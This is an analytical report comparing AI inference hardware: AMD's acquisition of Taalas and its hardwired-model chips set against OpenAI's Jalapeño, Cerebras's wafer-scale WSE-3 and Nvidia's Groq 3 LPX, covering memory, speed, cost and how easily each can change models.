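| Arrangement | What the Taalas chips do | What passes between the chips | When a new main model comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill on GPUs, decode on Taalas chips | Write the whole answer | The prompt's KV cache, once per request | GPUs do both jobs until new chips arrive |
| Speculative decoding | Draft tokens for a larger model | A few token numbers per check | Old chips still work if the vocabulary is the same |
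| Experts on Taalas chips | Run the experts | A list of several thousand numbers, twice per layer | GPUs hold the experts until new chips arrive |

Speculative decoding would be the easiest to try, since it needs only one small hardwired model and could speed up a large model that Taalas's chips can't yet hold. Running all the decoding on Taalas's chips would give the fastest answers, but a frontier model would need dozens of working HC2 chips. AMD's phrase "system-level solutions" would cover any of these arrangements.

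### AMD's other ways to speed up inference

Taalas is a small part of AMD's effort to sell more hardware for inference, which has overtaken training as the main use of AI chips, according to AMD figures that Futurum cites. Most of that effort still goes into GPUs. AMD's second-quarter results (2026) list the launch of the MI400 series, which includes the MI455X for large AI systems and the MI430X for scientific computing and government-backed AI projects. eWeek reports that Anthropic has agreed to deploy up to two gigawatts of these GPUs, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027.

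AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are already running their models on Helios. Kovar mentions plans for about three gigawatts of AMD hardware in 2027. Taalas has no comparable shipments, customers or planned deployments.

AMD helped design a custom version of its MI450-class GPU for Meta. Futurum describes the chip as tuned to Meta's workloads but still a GPU, so Meta can load a new model at any time. The chip is much less specialized than Taalas's, and its design shows that at least one very large customer wants a custom chip that still lets it change models.

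The partnership with Cerebras covers customers who need faster answers than GPUs alone can give. Taalas's chips could compete with Cerebras for the same customers, but Cerebras can serve a model that changes every few months, while Taalas makes sense for a heavily used model that stays the same. AMD may also want its own fast decoder so it doesn't have to share the revenue with a partner.

AMD's earlier purchases mostly improve the hardware it already sells. In June 2025, AMD (2025) bought Brium, whose engineers worked on compilers, the software that translates a model into instructions for a chip. Brium optimizes models before they reach the hardware, and AMD wanted its help with new formats such as MXFP4, a standard 4-bit format of the kind HC2 is supposed to use. MK1, which AMD bought in November 2025, makes software that speeds up inference on Instinct GPUs and was already handling more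 than a trillion tokens a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD snaps up MK1 to accelerate inference and reasoning on Instinct GPUs* (2025). In June 2026, AMD (2026) bought MEXT, whose software lets a server use flash storage as extra memory by making it behave more like DRAM.

Untether AI, the Toronto startup whose engineers AMD hired in 2025, is the closest precedent for the Taalas purchase. Its inference chips also put memory and computing close together to avoid moving data. SiliconANGLE's *AMD bags team behind AI chipmaker Untether AI* (2025) reported that AMD didn't buy Untether's products or other assets, and that Untether stopped selling and supporting its chips. AMD said it wanted the engineers to work on AI software and chip design.

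A similar outcome is possible for Taalas, but less likely because AMD bought the whole company this time and has said twice that it will use the technology. It is also paying far more. By November 2025, AMD had spent $36 million that year on its smaller acquisitions, including Brium and the Untether deal. The guaranteed payment for Taalas is more than 40 times that.

### Did AMD buy a chip or a fast way to design chips?

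Futurum calls the inference product a "cover story" and argues that AMD mainly wanted Taalas's engineers and its automated process for turning a trained model into a chip in about two months. Ten days before AMD announced the deal, the design-software company Synopsys introduced AI agents, built with Microsoft, that do much of the work of designing a chip, and AMD was evaluating them. Futurum expects AMD to combine these agents with Taalas's process to make many more kinds of chip, each for a workload large enough to justify its cost. These might include fully hardwired chips and GPUs with one section customized for a particular customer.

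Harold, writing for Jon Peddie Research, also thinks the process may be worth more to AMD than a finished product, but only if AMD can make it repeatable. He sees a natural fit because AMD has the design staff, manufacturing relationships and large customers that Taalas lacked, and can keep selling Instinct GPUs for everything that needs flexibility.

AMD clearly didn't pay $1.5 billion for the HC1 chip itself. HC1 demonstrates Taalas's method, but few customers would buy it to run Llama 3.1 8B. Any later product will also need a quick process for building new models into chips, because customers replace their models so often.

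Futurum's broader argument is weaker, because Taalas's process probably can't customize GPUs as quickly as it does hardwired models. Taalas can work quickly because it changes only two layers of wiring. Customizing part of a GPU would usually mean moving transistors, which requires new masks for most of the chip and far more testing. Experience from building HC1 would help in designing another base chip, but it doesn't provide an automated way to design any chip in two months.

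The two-month figure is also unproven. Futurum writes that Taalas has "proved it ships silicon in two months", but ends the same article by listing the figure among the company claims that still need validation. Futurum also discloses that it has done research or advisory work for companies named in the article. This is common among analyst firms, but it is another reason to treat Futurum's enthusiasm with some caution.

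In its own, simpler account, AMD emphasized faster, more efficient inference and systems that combine Taalas's technology with Instinct GPUs, and didn't mention a two-month design process. The omission doesn't refute Futurum, because a company has good reasons to keep such plans quiet. But AMD repeated this account three months later, and it fits what AMD was already doing with Cerebras.

Harold's version is the most convincing because it needs both the process and the chip. In the mostly programmable system he proposes, AMD would have to replace the hardwired chips each time their model changed. If AMD's next announcement about Taalas is a second hardwired model running beside Instinct GPUs, that would support Harold's reading. Another custom GPU like Meta's, designed by Taalas's engineers and with no model in its wiring, would support Futurum's.

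## What have Nvidia and OpenAI done about the same problem?

OpenAI, Cerebras and Nvidia have all built hardware that generates answers faster than ordinary GPUs. Their chips keep the model's weights in rewritable memory instead of fixing them in the wiring, so the owner can change the model without buying new chips. The chips differ mainly in the kind of memory they use, which determines how many chips a large model needs.

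### OpenAI kept the HBM and redesigned the rest

On June 24, 2026, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip built only for running language models (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI did the core design itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom, an American chip company, helped make the design manufacturable and supplied networking technology.

Like a GPU, Jalapeño keeps its weights in HBM, so it can hold large models and switch between them easily. Each chip reads its memory at 15.4 terabytes per second, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026). That is three times the H200's rate. It would still limit one chip to about 3,700 tokens per second in Taalas's Llama test with 4-bit weights, less than a quarter of HC1's speed.

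OpenAI tried to waste less of the bandwidth. In a GPU, data passes through several levels of shared memory, and the processor's cores often wait for one another. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip divides its cores and its HBM into slices and gives each group of cores a short path to its own slice of memory. Programmers put the weights and the KV cache where the cores will need them, and a dedicated network combines the results. The chip does its multiplication in a "systolic array", a grid of multipliers that holds a block of weights still while the inputs stream through it. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) places this in the same broad family as Google's AI chips. The grid holds only a small part of a model at once, so the chip must keep fetching weights from HBM.

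In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño ran DeepSeek R1 at 700 tokens per second for one user, compared with 169 on Nvidia's GB300. R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, or about 18.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, and eight Jalapeño chips have enough memory bandwidth to read that 6,700 times per second. Although Jalapeño was designed to avoid delays, it reached only about a tenth of that limit, or less if the test used more than eight chips.

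Jalapeño is specialized in its memory layout, its network and its arithmetic, which uses low-precision formats that suit language models. Its cores remain programmable, and OpenAI's engineers showed Shan and colleagues the chip running the video game *Doom*. Each new family of models needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the cores. OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that its engineers and its AI coding tool, Codex, got three models that weren't in the original plan running at high performance within two months.

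Taalas also claims two months for a new model, but OpenAI's two months covered three models and required no manufacturing. On OpenAI's chip, a new version of a model with the same structure should need little more than new weights. Developing the chip took much longer. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to sending the plans to the factory, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring. OpenAI has to repeat that work only once per generation of chip, however often its models change.

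OpenAI gave up some peak computing power and the ability to train models on these chips in exchange for faster answers. The revised version of Jalapeño can do 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about a quarter fewer than one of the two processor dies in Nvidia's new Rubin GPU, though it uses less power. The chip depends heavily on well-tuned software, and TechInsights considers its current software immature. OpenAI is keeping the chip for its own use.

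The performance figures come from OpenAI, although Shan and colleagues watched the tests in its laboratory. At full load, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. OpenAI also gives a ratio of 104 for R1, but that compares Jalapeño with the GB300 at the GB300's fastest setting for a single user, where the GB300 is least efficient. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, which are easier to handle than the long, repeated exchanges of AI agents. Rubin is a fairer comparison than Blackwell because it uses the same generation of HBM as Jalapeño. The two produce almost the same number of tokens per dollar, although Rubin's result used speculative decoding and Jalapeño's did not.

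OpenAI would be close to an ideal customer for single-model chips, but it chose a chip, Jalapeño, that can run any language model. OpenAI began the design in mid-2024, long before HC1 appeared, so it wasn't rejecting Taalas's results. But it is already working on two more generations, and it lists support for changing model architectures among Jalapeño's strengths.

### Cerebras turns a whole wafer into one chip

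Chipmakers normally print dozens of processors on a silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras keeps almost the whole wafer as a single chip, with wiring across the gaps where the cuts would have been. Its current chip, the WSE-3, measures about 46,000 square millimeters and has 900,000 small cores. Every wafer has some defects, so the design includes spare cores and routes data around the broken ones.

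Each core has about 48 kilobytes of SRAM beside it, for a total of 44 gigabytes. Cerebras gives the combined bandwidth as 21 petabytes per second, more than 4,000 times the H200's. HBM is poorly suited to a wafer-sized chip because its stacks normally sit along a processor's edges, and most of the wafer's cores are far from an edge.

The wafer can hold Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits per weight, with about 28 gigabytes left for conversations, while HC1 has less than one gigabyte for them. But a model with a trillion weights would need 12 wafers at 4 bits per weight (500 gigabytes) or 23 at 8 bits, before counting any KV cache.

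Cerebras uses a lot of silicon and power to keep its memory rewritable. HC1 stores 3 to 6 gigabytes of weights in 815 square millimeters, four to eight times as much per square millimeter as the wafer's SRAM. Each wafer draws about 15 kilowatts, so 12 would draw about 180. Fifty HC2 chips would draw 10 kilowatts if each used as much power as an HC1 card, though Taalas has not published HC2's power use. But Cerebras's system already exists, and customers can use it to run models released later.

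### What Nvidia got from Groq

On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra, and other employees moved to Nvidia. The license is non-exclusive, and Groq continues as an independent company with its own cloud service.

News reports put the price of Nvidia's Groq deal at $20 billion, but Nvidia's annual filing lists $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The other $3 billion may be pay for employees who stay. Of the $17 billion, Nvidia assigned $2.5 billion to Groq's technology and $14.4 billion to goodwill, which includes the value of a hired team. The $17 billion is 11 times AMD's guaranteed payment for Taalas.

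US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia's chief executive that the structure of the Groq deal appeared designed to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Former Groq engineers have since sued Groq's board over the deal, alleging that it kept billions of dollars from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*). AMD bought Taalas outright, so it had to wait for approvals but got the whole company.

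Nvidia has already turned the technology into a product, the Groq 3 language processing unit (LPU), which it introduced in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. Each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM, about twice as much as Groq's earlier chip, and reads it at 150 terabytes per second. A Rubin GPU reads its HBM at 22 terabytes per second but has 288 gigabytes of it, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. The LPU's memory is about seven times as fast, but it would take 576 LPUs to hold as much as one GPU.

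Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack holds 256 LPUs, with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total. Storing a trillion weights at 4 bits each would take 1,000 LPUs, or about four racks. At 8 bits, the precision Nvidia quotes for the chip's arithmetic, it would take about eight racks. Taalas's planned HC2 would hold 20 times as many 4-bit weights as one LPU.

Because so many chips work on each token, the delays in starting each exchange of results add up. GPUs set the order of data transfers while a program is running. Groq's compiler instead plans every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so a chip can send a result as soon as it is ready, without checking whether the receiver is free or waiting for other traffic. To change the model, the operator needs a new schedule and new weights, but no new hardware.

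### LPUs and GPUs share the work

Nvidia sells the LPX to work alongside Rubin GPUs and describes three ways to combine them. The LPUs can write the whole answer, draft tokens for a larger model, or run that model's experts. AMD could use Taalas's chips in the same three ways.

Running only a large model's experts on LPUs saves few chips, because the experts contain nearly all of the model's weights. Running a draft model takes far fewer chips. A draft model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits would fit on 16 LPUs, while Taalas fits a model of that size on one HC1, but at lower precision.

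Connecting the two kinds of chip is difficult. LPUs follow a fixed timetable and GPUs don't, so Nvidia puts a reprogrammable chip between them to coordinate the exchange of data, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026). AMD may need something similar if it splits the work on each token between Taalas's chips and its own GPUs.

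Unlike HC1, the LPX has a published speed from an outside tester. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Google's Gemma 4 31B with 100,000-token prompts, using a system in Nvidia's data centers. With 10,000-token prompts, the speed was 3,382, so longer prompts didn't slow it down. Nvidia says the setup caused no loss of precision or quality.

HC1 is five times as fast as the LPX, but its model is about a quarter of the size. Multiplying each system's speed by the number of weights in its model gives about 136 trillion weights per second for HC1 and 106 trillion for the LPX. HC1 uses only a single 200-watt card. However, its weights have fewer bits, and the 100,000-token test wouldn't fit in its memory.

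The LPX result also shows that moving weights into SRAM doesn't remove every delay. If all 256 chips read their shares of Gemma at once, they could read the whole model in less than two microseconds, even at 16 bits per weight, but the system took about 290 microseconds per token. Most of that time must go to calculating, exchanging results and waiting for earlier steps to finish. Taalas avoids the exchanges between chips only when a model fits on one chip.

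Nvidia gets the extra speed by giving up some total output. ServeTheHome reports that the LPUs improve the highest speeds per user by up to five times, but that efficiency falls as the LPUs take on more of the work. Nvidia itself claims up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt, but that figure compares the combined system with the older GB200 at 400 tokens per second per user. The comparison uses a model with two trillion weights, and the published result for a model of that size is a projection.

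On August 24, Nvidia announced that the LPX was in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud company to adopt it. Downing reports that Groq itself now plans to deploy the racks.

### Taalas beside its rivals

The table starts with Nvidia's ordinary GPU and runs roughly from the most flexible hardware to the least. The chip counts cover only the weights, at 4 bits each, and leave out the memory needed for conversations.

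| Hardware | Where the weights sit | Can the owner change the model? | Chips for a trillion weights | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | HBM | Yes | 2 | Shipping; first systems reached customers around August |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | HBM | Yes, with new kernels for a new model family | Minimum not published; OpenAI tested groups of 8 and 32 | Deployment planned to begin by the end of the year |
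| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM across a whole wafer | Yes | 12 wafers | In commercial use |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | SRAM on many small chips | Yes, with a new schedule | 1,000, in about four racks | In full production since August |
| Taalas | Mask ROM | No, apart from small adapters | 50 HC2 chips | HC1 in a public demo; HC2 not yet shown |

Jalapeño is further from widespread use than OpenAI's target suggests. In August, OpenAI had only engineering samples, and Shan and colleagues expected production to increase gradually during 2027, with most chips arriving late that year. HC2 could appear before Jalapeño is common, but Nvidia and Cerebras already have fast hardware that customers can use without committing to one model.

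OpenAI also disagrees with Nvidia and AMD about dividing inference between different kinds of chip. It runs prefill and decode on the same Jalapeño chips because the mix of work changes during the day. With separate groups, a rush of long prompts can leave the decode chips idle while requests wait for prefill, and a rush of long answers can leave the prefill chips idle while requests wait for decode. Sending the KV cache from one group to the other also takes time and power. Shan and colleagues extend the argument to speculative decoding, where communication between the draft chips and the main chips can use up the time drafting saves.

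This is a bigger risk for AMD's combination than for a system made only of GPUs, because an idle Taalas chip can't take over another model's work. Shan and colleagues think separate groups can still be worthwhile when demand is large, stable and predictable. A buyer would already need that kind of demand to justify a single-model chip.
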